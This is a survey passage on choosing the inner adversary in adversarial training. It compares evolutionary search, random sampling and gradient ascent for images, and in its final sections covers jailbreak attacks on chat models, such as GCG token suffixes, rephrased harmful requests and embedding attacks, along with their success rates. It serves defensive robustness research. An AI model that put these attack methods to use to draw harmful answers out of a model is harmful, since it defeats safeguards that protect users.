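
Training with CMA-ES gave the lowest worst error on all four tasks, 1.4 to 2.6 times lower than the next best method. The network did slightly worse on typical scenes than it did with uniform training and Muon. On the pose task, the median error rose by 11 mm while the worst error fell by 353 mm. On the chair tasks, the median errors after CMA-ES training were about what the network would get if it were undecided about two to five of the 65,536 pixels in a picture.

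Selecting the worst scenes from a uniform batch helps little because the worst scenes in the whole space hardly ever appear in the batch. For a uniformly trained normals network, scenes with more than about 8° of error fill at most three millionths of the space, so we would expect at most about 15 of them in 5.12 million uniform draws.

For both chair tasks and for pose, all five networks trained with CMA-ES had lower worst errors than all five trained with any other method. The results for normals were less clear. Four of the five CMA-ES networks had worst errors between 19.1° and 28.3°, but the fifth reached 44.3°, and only the comparison with uniform training under Adam was statistically significant. Nugent and Deng estimated that with five seeds they would detect a 1.5-fold difference only a third of the time, so they repeated the experiment with 15.

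The average was again 27°, and CMA-ES training was now significantly better than every alternative (p ≤ 0.002). But two of the 15 networks still had worst errors above 40°. The scenes that produced those errors caused an average error of only 15.7° in other networks trained the same way, so the method can leave severe failures that are specific to one run.

The advantage also depends on the search used for scoring. On Chair-Full, TuRBO found an average worst error of 0.51 on the networks trained with CMA-ES and 0.41 on those trained uniformly with Muon, so scoring with TuRBO alone would have made CMA-ES training look slightly harmful. CMA-ES found 24 of the 25 final worst cases on this task, and the large gap in the table consists mostly of failures that only CMA-ES was good at finding.

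### Earlier evolutionary searches in training

Training against an evolutionary search is an older idea. Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, searched for sequences of changes to colour, brightness and contrast that would worsen a model's performance when applied to every image. They first compared random search with a genetic algorithm on a face detector that found 87.8% of the faces in unaltered pictures. With sequences of three changes, 15,000 random draws lowered this to 78.9%, and six genetic searches of about 1,000 evaluations each lowered it to 70.5%. With sequences of five, random search lowered it to 51.6% and genetic search to 17.4%. The genetic search's lead grew from 8.4 to 34.2 percentage points in the larger space, even though it used fewer evaluations.

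During training, Volpi and Murino ran a new search every few epochs and added the worst sequence of alterations it found to a growing list, which they used to alter the training images. Keeping old failures in the training data makes the model less likely to forget how to handle them. Each search tried only about 100 sequences. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random search scored 86.7% under a genetic attack, while those trained with genetic search scored 91.3%. But the random-search score varied by five points between runs, and for labelling street scenes the two searches trained equally robust models.

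*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate genetic search for each training image. The search keeps a population of alterations and recombines and changes them once per epoch, and the network trains on the worst. With ten evaluations per image, the search took about as long as worst-of-10. The table shows average robust accuracy over 15 networks with three kinds of change (rotation, shift and shear) and over 13 networks with six (those three plus zoom, brightness and contrast).

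| Training | Three kinds of change | Six kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst-of-10 | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Genetic search, 10 evaluations | 79.9% | 66.0% |

The genetic search beat worst-of-10 on every network, and its lead grew from 4.6 to 6.6 points as the space got larger. Barbany Mayor's evolution strategy did worse than worst-of-10 with the same number of evaluations, perhaps because it stored only one alteration per image, so an outdated result could affect it more than it would a whole population. Gao and colleagues could also skip the search for images the network already handled well, which cut training time by 25% compared with worst-of-10 and still gave about 3 points higher robust accuracy. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications* likewise found that genetic augmentation beat two random methods for classifying images from an industrial data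 set of user interfaces.

Searching for failures once, after training, seems to work less well than searching throughout training. A fixed set of failures goes out of date as soon as the weights change, and a continuing search can look for new ones. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) used CMA-ES to find failures of a classifier on artificial data with 100 dimensions. They added 20,000 of these failures to 100,000 ordinary training points and retrained, but CMA-ES could still find a failure near every point they tested. Gao and colleagues compared their method, which searches during training, with retraining for five extra epochs on previously found failures. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 70.7% with their method and 43.7% with retraining.

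### How the choice of parameters can hide failures

Adaptive search relies on similar parameters giving similar losses, and the designer of a generator can easily break this link. In an early version of the chair scenes, Nugent and Deng computed each object's colour by hashing its other parameters, so moving a chair slightly gave it an unrelated colour. Changing other parameters could swap several objects at once. In the final version, colour depends only on the object's appearance parameter, and each object has its own type parameter.

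The early version made failures harder for the search to find. On Chair-Simple networks trained with CMA-ES, searching each network separately found an average worst error of 1.13, but this rose to 3.11 when Nugent and Deng tried the scenes found on other networks. The corresponding figures for the final version were 1.77 and 2.16. Searching one network at a time therefore made the early networks look more robust than the final ones, although the cross-model test showed they were less robust.

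Training also suffered, and on the early Chair-Simple scenes CMA-ES training did no better than weighting uniform draws by their loss. Across both chair tasks and pose, it was significantly better in six of 12 comparisons using the early generators and in all 12 using the final ones. Nugent and Deng also changed the number of parameters and some training details, so the smoother parameters may not account for the whole improvement.

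Scrambling the colours doesn't change uniform sampling's chance of finding a failure, as long as the same scenes remain equally common. Adaptive search loses its advantage in the scrambled space, and it may do worse than uniform sampling if it concentrates on a region that looked promising only by chance.

### Adding gradient ascent to the comparison

Nugent and Deng did not test a gradient adversary, so their results show that adaptive sampling can beat uniform sampling but not how either compares with gradient ascent. The renderer for their chair and pose scenes is differentiable, but the discrete choices of object and position would block the gradient for some parameters. Madan and colleagues tried gradient descent through a differentiable renderer, with ten camera parameters and 11 for each light. It worked poorly, which they attributed to the small number of dimensions. They then used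 CMA-ES to search near scenes that one network had classified correctly, and for 71% of those scenes they found a camera setting that caused an error. These changes moved the camera by less than 2% of its range on average.

Gradient ascent did much better in a smoother space. In *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that solve physics problems with the help of simulated optical hardware. The adversary controls 32 manufacturing and alignment errors, such as a slightly misplaced mask or an unfocused lens, each within a small tolerance. It searches for the combination that gives the network the highest average error on 64 test problems.

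For most networks trained on random errors of this kind, 30 steps of gradient ascent from near the centre of the space were the strongest single search. In three of the four tasks, they reached 97–100% of the highest error that any search found. CMA-ES reached 73–90% after 1,200 evaluations and was still improving, while the worst of 1,000 uniform draws reached 42–71%. Gradient ascent also needed far less computation than either, since 30 steps take only 30 forward and 30 backward passes.

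Roy and colleagues gave uniform sampling the same 16,256 evaluations as all their targeted searches combined, but the targeted searches still found errors 1.21 to 2.26 times as high as uniform sampling did on all 24 networks tested. Sampling only the corners of the space, where every parameter is at one of its limits, worked better than uniform sampling and came within 10% of the targeted searches on eight networks. If the loss rises steadily towards the limits, sampling only the corners avoids many points with low loss, much as a full-size step does in pixel space.

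The contrast with rotations probably comes from the shape of the loss. Small hardware errors change the output gradually, and averaging over 64 problems smooths the loss further. With a useful gradient, 32 parameters are enough for gradient ascent to beat both kinds of sampling. Roy and colleagues also fine-tuned on a mixture of random hardware errors and ones found by gradient ascent. This gave the lowest worst error of six training methods for every task and seed, even under attacks not used in training.

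## Can sampling and gradient ascent be combined?

An inner adversary can combine sampling and gradient ascent by choosing at random where there is no useful gradient and tuning the rest with gradient steps. Dividing the choices this way has made networks more robust in several tests. Other methods add noise to every gradient step, or replace the maximum loss with a high quantile that can be estimated from random draws. It is unclear whether the added noise helps. In pixel space, a network trained for a quantile has almost no protection against deliberate attacks.

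### Random operations with adversarial blending

AugMix, a popular form of random augmentation, runs an image through three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotations and shifts. It then blends the three results with the original in random proportions. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, kept the random operations but chose the proportions by gradient ascent:

1. Draw the operations and their severity at random, and apply the three chains to the image.
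2. Start from a random balance m between the original and the altered images, and from three random numbers p. A softmax function turns p into three positive weights that add up to 1.
3. Move m and each p by 0.1 in the direction that raises the loss, and clip m to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat up to ten times, but stop as soon as the network misclassifies the blend.
5. Train on the original and the blend, with a penalty if the network's outputs differ.

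The choice between a rotation and a shift has no gradient, but the blend is a weighted sum of finished images, so it is easy to differentiate with respect to the weights. Gradient ascent has only three free parameters to adjust here, so drawing ten random sets of weights and keeping the worst might work as well. Wang and colleagues did not include this method in their comparison.

The AugMax paper tests the method on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, to the CIFAR-10 test images. One network scored 71.7% after ordinary training, 89.1% with AugMix and 92.1% with AugMax. Part of the gain comes from a new normalisation layer introduced with AugMax. When a second network used this layer with both methods, AugMax beat AugMix by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 points on the CIFAR-100 version.

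The next table shows results on the CIFAR-100 version when the adversary controlled different parts of the alteration. The adversary chose severities by taking the worst of five random draws.

| What the adversary chooses | Unaltered images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Blending weights (AugMax) | 78.5% | 64.0% |
| Severity of the operations | 72.4% | 56.9% |
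| Severity and blending weights | 56.6% | 38.7% |
| Every pixel (PGD) | 60.9% | 47.7% |

Giving the adversary control over both severity and blending made the network much worse, even on unaltered images. Wang and colleagues conclude that training images need to be varied as well as hard. In one of the two versions where the adversary chose severity, a separate attack also distorted the image, so severity may not explain all of the damage.

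Stopping at the first error keeps the search short. One pass through ImageNet took 5,264 seconds with AugMax, compared with 3,622 for AugMix and 37,162 for PGD training. But accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs rose only slightly, from 34.6% to 35.0%.

### Patches with a searched location

A printed patch stuck on a traffic sign can change every pixel it covers by any amount, and an attacker can also choose where to put it. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained networks against patches of 8 × 8 pixels on images of 32 × 32. They kept the patch off the central 10 × 10 pixels so that it would not hide the object, which leaves 336 possible positions. The patch has 192 colour values, which gradient ascent can adjust, but its position changes in whole pixels and has no gradient. Their search alternates between the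 two:

1. Start with random colours at a random allowed position.
2. Take one signed gradient step on the colours, and clip them to the valid range.
3. Try moving the patch by two pixels, either in one random direction or in all four.
4. Keep the move that raises the loss most, or leave the patch in place if none does.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return the patch with the highest loss found.

A CIFAR-10 network trained on patches with random colours and positions had only 0.1% accuracy under the strongest version of the attack. The linear model predicts this failure for sampling in 192 dimensions.

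The next table shows accuracy under the same attack for networks trained with gradient-optimised colours. Rao and colleagues first trained with 25 colour steps for every method, then repeated the training with 50 forward passes per attack. GTSRB is the traffic sign dataset.

| Patch position in training | CIFAR-10, 25 steps | CIFAR-10, 50 forward passes | GTSRB, 25 steps | GTSRB, 50 forward passes |
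|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.7% | 64.3% | 83.6% | 80.0% |
| Searched, one direction per step | 37.2% | 37.2% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Searched, four directions per step | 54.9% | 43.5% | 89.4% | 76.8% |

With equal numbers of colour steps, searching in four directions raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 18 points. But this search needs five forward passes per colour step, so a limit of 50 passes allows only ten steps. Random positions allow 50 steps under the same limit, and training with them produced a much more robust network. On GTSRB, searching in one direction was best even with the same number of forward passes.

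The limit favours random positions because it excludes backward passes. Fifty colour steps at a random position take 100 passes in total, compared with 75 for the one-direction search and 60 for the four-direction search. But this does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, since the four-direction search with 25 steps takes 150 passes and still scored only 54.9%. On that data set, better colours seem to help more than a better position, perhaps because repeated training visits cover the 336 positions anyway. Each score comes from one trained network, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

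None of these networks were less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images than networks trained with random patches. The four-direction version misclassified 8.8% of these images, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.

### Noise in every gradient step

Random starts and N-FGSM add noise once, before the gradient step or steps. Langevin sampling adds new noise at every step, so the search keeps moving and spends more time where the loss is high. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) used it as an inner adversary.

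Their argument replaces the single worst alteration with a probability distribution λ over Δ:

max over δ of L(δ) = sup over λ of E [ L(δ) ], with δ drawn from λ

No average can exceed the maximum, and a distribution that concentrates around the worst case comes as close to it as we like. If there is a limit on how concentrated λ can be, the best distribution gives each alteration a probability density proportional to max(L(δ) − μ, 0). Losses below the cut-off μ get no probability, and higher losses get more. Since the right cut-off is unknown, Robey and colleagues set it to zero and aim for a density proportional to the loss itself. The update is

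δ ← Π( δ + η · sign( ∇ log L(δ) + √(2ηT) · ξ ) )

where η is the step size, ξ is fresh random noise and T is a "temperature" that sets how strong the noise is. When T is zero, only the gradient of log L remains inside the sign. This gradient equals ∇L/L, and since the loss is positive, it has the same sign as ∇L in every coordinate. The update is then exactly a PGD step.

The paper's pseudocode differs slightly from its formula, adding the noise to a gradient step without the sign.

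The resulting method, DALE, trained a CIFAR-10 network that was 85.0% accurate on unaltered images and 50.1% under 20-step PGD. A network trained with PGD scored 83.8% and 48.1%, and each pass through the data took about two thirds as long as with DALE. However, DALE also uses a different loss and caps the loss on unaltered images by adjusting its weight during training. With a fixed weight, DALE's best accuracy under PGD fell from 51.7% to 49.5%, so at least part of the improvement comes from this adjustment.

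DALE's noise was tiny. Robey and colleagues tried noise coefficients from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹ and found that robustness deteriorated above 10⁻⁴, the value they used for CIFAR-10. Noise of that size added directly to the pixels would change a colour value by about a fortieth of one level on the 0–255 scale. DALE is therefore very close to PGD, and only comparing DALE with and without the noise could show whether the noise contributes anything.

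There is also a reason to expect larger noise to hurt. In the linear model with 3,072 equally weighted colour values, the loss can't be negative anywhere in Δ, so it must start at least as high as the largest possible rise. Sampling in exact proportion to the loss would then favour harmful alterations so slightly that the average rise would be at most 0.011% of the maximum, which is hardly better than uniform noise. DALE finds strong attacks because it behaves like gradient ascent rather than an exact sampler.

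### Between the average and the maximum

To concentrate on high losses, a sampler can raise the loss to a power. With small steps and bell-curve noise, Langevin sampling at temperature T draws alterations with a density proportional to L^(1/T), so a lower temperature favours high losses more strongly. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use such powers to define an objective between the average loss and the maximum:

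( E [ L(δ)^q ] )^(1/q)

With q = 1, the objective is the average loss over random alterations, and as q grows it approaches the maximum loss. Suppose the loss is 10 on 1% of Δ and zero elsewhere. The objective is then 0.1 for q = 1, 1 for q = 2, 6.3 for q = 10 and 9.5 for q = 100.

Uniform draws estimate this objective badly when q is large because rare high losses dominate it. In the example, 100 draws miss the harmful 1% altogether 37% of the time and then give an estimate of zero. Rice and colleagues instead move gradually from uniform sampling to sampling near the worst case:

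1. Raise an exponent t from 0 to q in equal stages.
2. At each stage, use random steps guided by the gradient to draw an alteration with a density proportional to L^t.
3. Take the geometric mean of the losses from all stages.

This works because the derivative of log E[L^t] with respect to t is the average of log L under the density used at that stage. Integrating this average from t = 0 to q gives log E[L^q], and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the objective. If the loss isn't differentiable, a sampler that needs only loss values can perform the second step.

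Each stage needs several gradient steps, and Rice and colleagues acknowledge that this makes training much less practical than evaluation. The objective can also be far below the maximum loss even when q is large. In the linear model with 3,072 colour values, the objective at q = 1,000 is at most about 5% of the way from the loss on the unaltered image to the maximum.

### Training for a quantile

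*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses an objective that is easier to interpret. It ignores the worst share ρ of the alterations, where ρ is a chosen tolerance such as 1%, and takes the highest loss among the rest. This is a quantile of the loss over Δ.

The number of draws needed to estimate a quantile follows from counting. Draw n alterations and use the loss that ranks ρn-th from the top as the estimate. The number of draws above the true quantile averages ρn, with a standard deviation of √(nρ(1 − ρ)). Suppose we want 95% confidence that the share of Δ above our estimate is within a relative error r of ρ. Then 1.96 standard deviations must be no more than rρn, which gives

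n ≈ 3.84 · (1 − ρ) / (r² · ρ)

For a relative error of 50%, this is about 140 draws at ρ = 10% and about 1,500 at ρ = 1%. If an upper limit on the quantile is enough, the highest of 299 draws suffices for ρ = 1%, by the rank bound. These counts do not grow with the number of dimensions, unlike the number of draws needed to approach the maximum.

A quantile is hard to train on directly, so Robey and colleagues use the average of the losses above it, known in finance as the conditional value at risk. For each image, the algorithm keeps a threshold α:

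1. Draw 20 random alterations and compute their losses.
2. Raise α if more than a share ρ of the losses reach it, and lower it if fewer do. Repeat with new draws if needed.
3. Update the network's weights using only the losses above α.

If ρ is one twentieth, the ideal threshold leaves only the highest of the 20 losses, so the method becomes worst-of-20. Even if α is adjusted only once, the draws take about as much computation as ten-step PGD. Robey and colleagues describe their method as considerably more efficient than adversarial training, which could be true of running time if the draws run in parallel.

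The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for noise of up to 8/255 per colour value. The last column shows the share of images that a network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random draws.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD | 99% of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% |
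| Power of the loss (Rice and colleagues) | 85.1% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| Quantile | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Quantile training kept nearly all the accuracy on unaltered images and did best under random noise, but it provided no protection against PGD, scoring lower than ordinary training. On MNIST, it was 26.0% accurate under PGD, compared with 94.5% for training with PGD.

The quantile-trained network leads under random noise because it is more accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy drops 5.3 points when it has to withstand 99% of random draws, while the PGD-trained network's drops only 2.1. In the larger benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, training against gradient attacks usually did better, so this ranking may not hold generally.

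It is also unclear how much the quantile itself contributes. With 20 draws and ρ = 0.01, there is an 82% chance that none falls in the worst 1%. Robey and colleagues chose ρ by trying values from 0.01 to 4 and found that larger ones tended to work better, perhaps because training was unstable at small ones. When ρ is above 1, the threshold keeps falling until every draw counts, and the method trains on the average of all 20. Some of its advantage over ordinary noise augmentation may therefore come from using more draws per image.

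### Why the quantile costs so little accuracy

Robey and colleagues consider a linear classifier for two classes with bell-curve distributions. They prove that, for any fixed tolerance above zero, the accuracy it must give up for quantile robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The accuracy it must give up for robustness to the true worst case does not shrink as d grows.

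The reason is that nearly all alterations are almost harmless to a linear classifier, which also makes random sampling weak in pixel space. Suppose Δ is a ball of radius ε in 3,072 dimensions. Only 1% of its volume lies more than about 0.04ε from the centre in any given direction. A classifier that ignores the worst 1% therefore only has to withstand a shift of about 0.04ε, while an attacker can shift the image by the full ε. The theorem shows that quantile robustness is easy to achieve in high dimensions, but it offers little protection there for the same reason.

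With fewer dimensions, a quantile is much closer to the maximum. In the linear model with equal weights and a separate limit on each parameter, the 1% quantile of the rise in loss is 74% of the maximum with three parameters and 2.4% with 3,072. The same tolerance can therefore be strict for rotations and shifts but very weak for pixel noise.

### Attackers and weather

The maximum loss over Δ is the right target against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one harmful alteration and can use gradients to find it. It makes no difference to the attacker whether harmful alterations fill 1% of Δ or a trillionth of it, so if training tolerates rare failures, the attacker can exploit them.

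Natural variation isn't chosen to cause errors, so training against the worst case can sacrifice accuracy to prevent failures that almost never occur. Robey and colleagues argue that rare events account for much of the accuracy lost in worst-case training. Rice and colleagues add that the worst case may not be meaningful for some kinds of noise. Bell-curve noise, for example, has no upper limit, so its worst case can be arbitrarily far from the original image. The CIFAR-100 results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that training against the worst case of the wrong kind of change helps little with natural changes, since PGD training scored 47.7% on corrupted images and ordinary training 48.5%.

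Using a quantile still requires deciding how many failures are acceptable. A system that processes a million images a day and fails on 1% of them makes 10,000 errors a day. Those errors may also cluster, because fog that confuses a camera in one frame will probably still be there in the next. A quantile also depends on the distribution the samples are drawn from. If blizzards make up 0.5% of a generator's output but 10% of a northern winter, a network can meet a 1% tolerance in training and still fail in every blizzard. The maximum doesn't depend on how common blizzards are, as long as the perturbation set includes them.

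## Does the comparison change for text and language models?

With text, the best inner adversary is usually neither pure random sampling nor pure gradient ascent. An adversary has to swap whole words or pieces of words, and the gradient gives only an estimate of what each swap would do. When there are many possible swaps, training against a search that tests promising ones and builds on the results produces more robust models than training against random draws, but it takes a lot of computation. Training against gradient ascent on the model's internal vectors takes much less computation but protects against only some attacks that use real text.

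### Why words need a different search

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. An adversary can't change a token slightly the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls finding the worst text "a hard combinatorial problem".

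Gradients can still guide the search. If e is the embedding of the current token and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, the swap changes the loss by about

(e′ − e) · ∇L(e)

One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position. However, the estimate may be badly wrong because token embeddings can be far apart. Suppose that moving an embedding by δ raises the loss by δ − δ²/10, as in the earlier pixel example, and that the only replacement words lie at δ = 3 and δ = 12. The gradient predicts rises of 3 and 12, so the second word looks better, but the first word actually raises the loss by 2.1 and the second lowers it by 2.4.

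A search over words therefore has to run the model to test its candidates. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which several of the studies below use, shortlists promising swaps with the gradient, draws some of them at random, runs the model on each and keeps the one that works best for the attack. Each step is a worst-of-k search over swaps drawn from the gradient's shortlist.

The alternative is to run gradient ascent on the embeddings without converting the result back to words. In the example, it would settle near δ = 5, where the loss is highest but there is no word. Dékány and colleagues (2025) point out in *MixAT* that most altered embeddings match no text, so a model may train mostly on inputs that nobody could type.

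### Random draws against guided search over synonyms

The closest comparison of the two approaches comes from Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. They trained classifiers on short sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), and yes/no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ). The adversary could replace up to a tenth of the words with synonyms. One version was worst-of-k with k = 1,000. Another, best-first search, also ran the model up to 1,000 times per text, but used the results to decide what to try next:

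1. Hide each replaceable word in turn to see which position matters most.
2. Try the synonyms for that position.
3. Continue from the variant that gives the right label the lowest probability, even if that means going back to an earlier one.
4. Stop at the first error.

Choosing the position first reduces the number of runs. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so testing every single-word swap would take about 350 runs. Testing the positions and then one word's synonyms would take about 101.

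The table shows robust accuracy under two guided attacks, best-first search and an earlier greedy search called TextFooler, each allowed up to 2,000 runs of the model. The time columns compare training times with that of ordinary training.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | IMDB time | BoolQ | BoolQ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 1 | 50.0% | 1 |
| Gradient ascent on embeddings | 82.1% | 62.5% | 1.8 | 55.8% | 3.9 |
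| Eight random variants, unscored | 83.3% | 60.9% | 8 | 61.3% | 9 |
| Worst of 1,000 random variants | 84.9% | 68.5% | 249 | 66.0% | 280 |
| TextFooler at every update | 84.0% | 67.4% | 58 | 65.3% | 28 |
| Best-first search at every update | 85.3% | 78.9% | 271 | 68.7% | 216 |

Best-first search trained the most robust model on all three data sets, but its lead over random sampling depended on how many variants there were to search. An average SST-2 sentence has nine words, so the adversary may change only one and has about seven options. A thousand random draws will almost certainly include them all, and the two methods nearly tie. Ivgi and Berant estimate that an average IMDB review has 2 × 10⁶⁴ variants. Their estimate seems to ignore the limit on how many words can change, but there are about 10³⁷ variants even with the limit. On IMDB, best-first search leads by 10 points.

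The lead on BoolQ may be larger than the 2.7 points in the table. In a separate test, the model trained on the worst of 1,000 variants scored 60.1% under best-first search alone, compared with 69.0% for the model trained with that search. The 60.1% conflicts with the sampling-trained model's 66.0% in the table, because adding a second attack can't raise robust accuracy. The two figures may come from different training runs.

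The ranking changes when computation is taken into account. Training with TextFooler produced a model nearly as robust as training on the worst of 1,000 draws, in a quarter of the time on IMDB and a tenth of the time on BoolQ. Gradient ascent on embeddings was the best option on IMDB when computation was limited, beating eight unscored variants in less than a quarter of the time. On BoolQ, the unscored variants did better.

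The robustness from best-first search carried over to other synonym-substitution attacks. Under a genetic attack that no model had trained on, the IMDB model trained with best-first search scored 81.9% and the one trained with random sampling scored 79.6%. Both scored 87.0% under 2,000 random draws, so training with random sampling gave no advantage even against a random attack.

A stronger search is also better at finding edits that change the right answer. Ivgi and Berant asked graduate students to answer the BoolQ questions. The students were right 89.0% of the time on the original paragraphs, 91.5% after random edits and 83.5% after edits found by best-first search. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable answers to a text whose meaning has changed.

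### Random tokens against gradient-guided tokens

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, gave the adversary more freedom by letting it add any ten tokens to the end of a text, even nonsensical ones. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this allows about 10⁴⁷ endings. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters for tasks such as detecting spam. In each round of training, they attacked 200 more texts and then trained on 1,000 texts, some altered and some not.

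One adversary sampled up to 1,024 random endings per text at first and up to 2,048 by the end of training. The other ran GCG for 8 steps at first and 64 by the end. GCG tried 128 candidates per step, so it used about as many model runs as random sampling at first and four times as many by the end.

Training against GCG lowered the success rate of GCG attacks on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Training on random endings lowered it only from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and helped large models even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learn something simple from random endings, such as ignoring unexpected text, while large models need examples from a stronger attack to improve.

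However, their random adversary is weaker than worst-of-k because it stops at the first error and, if no draw causes one, returns the last draw instead of the one with the highest loss. So once a model can resist random endings, it trains mostly on ordinary random text. Keeping the worst draw would have made the comparison fairer, but with 10⁴⁷ possible endings, it probably would not have closed the gap.

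Robustness from GCG training carried over to some changes in the attack but not others. Models of every size also became more robust to BEAST, a weaker attack that builds an ending token by token without gradients. When the added tokens came nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably protected.

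Training on short endings may still protect against longer ones. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theoretical and experimental work by Fu and colleagues in which training against endings of one length protected against quadratically longer ones. If this holds generally, the inner adversary can search far fewer positions than a later attacker uses.

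Random sampling seems more useful when the alteration leaves the text unchanged. Most words can be split into tokens in several ways, but models are normally given only one. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that random splits lowered the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%. Training on uniformly random splits made models more robust to both random and adversarial changes.

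### Token search for chat models

For a chat model, the adversary looks for a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request. The prompt no longer has to stay close to an original. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt, so the perturbation set can include any wording.

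GCG is very slow on models of this size. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put the time for one prompt at 20 minutes on a single A100 graphics card, for a model with 7 billion parameters. They made training feasible by keeping a pool of 180 prompts and improving them gradually:

1. Pick eight prompts from the pool and take five GCG steps on each, using the current model.
2. Update the weights to make refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
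3. Every 50 updates, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh prompts to keep it varied.

A prompt that stays in the pool for all 500 updates gets about 110 steps. Training took 128 GPU-hours (16 hours on eight A100s). Searching from scratch at every update would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. Like Barbany Mayor's stored rotations, the pool relies on old attacks staying useful as the weights change.

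GCG then succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as those where another language model keeps rewriting the request. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training may need several kinds of attack.

### Gradient ascent on embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search over tokens with ten steps of gradient ascent on the embeddings. It caps the change to each embedding at 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. These ten steps take 10 forward and 10 backward passes per prompt, while five GCG steps take 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. The paper reports that, on one A100, a weight update took 3.2 seconds with embeddings and 1,568 seconds with GCG.

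They estimate a 299-fold saving over a whole training run, which is probably too high. Their calculation assumes that GCG training takes 2,000 updates with 256 prompts each, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500 updates with eight prompts each. Those figures reduce the factor to about 19. When Dékány and colleagues ran the embedding method, it took 13 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the 128 for GCG training.

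Training on altered embeddings considerably raised average robustness to three attacks using real text in all the models tested, although one attack that rewrites prompts still often succeeded against two of the models. The same training without altered embeddings gave no benefit. A single full-size step worked about as well as ten, with no sign of the catastrophic overfitting that often follows single-step training on images.

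Xhonneux and colleagues also found that models with a low loss under embedding attacks had a low loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. They suggest using embedding attacks as a substitute for GCG that needs less compute. But their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four data points, which is too few to rely on.

Other methods run gradient ascent on the vectors in a model's intermediate layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) treats this as an extension of embedding attacks and proposes ways to make the training more efficient.

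### Combining rephrased text with embedding attacks

Dékány and colleagues combined a random change to the text with gradient ascent on its embeddings. For half the training batches, their method rephrases each harmful request using a strategy drawn at random from a list of 40, then alters the embeddings of the new text. For the other half, it alters the embeddings of the original request. AugMax similarly chose image operations at random and tuned their proportions by gradient ascent.

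The table shows how often attacks succeeded against versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Under "Any attack", a request is a failure if at least one of seven kinds of attack, including asking directly, got a harmful answer. The next column gives a score for answering harmless requests that sound suspicious, where higher is better. The last column is calculated from the published training times on A100s and, for GCG, from Mazeika and colleagues' count of 500 updates.

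| Training | Rephrasing | Repeated rewriting | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests | GPU-seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| GCG with a stored pool | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | 922 |
| Embeddings only | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | 63 |
| Random rephrasing only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | 68 |
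| Rephrasing and embeddings | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | 96 |

Models trained on only one kind of alteration remained highly vulnerable to others. GCG training stopped GCG completely but left the model open to simple rephrasing, while training on rephrasing protected against rephrasing but left the model open to GCG. The combination removed most of both weaknesses and used about a tenth as much computation per update as GCG training. Adding GCG prompts to a tenth of the training mix lowered the success rate of "any attack" to 7.5%, but raised the time per update from 25 to 192 seconds on a newer graphics card.

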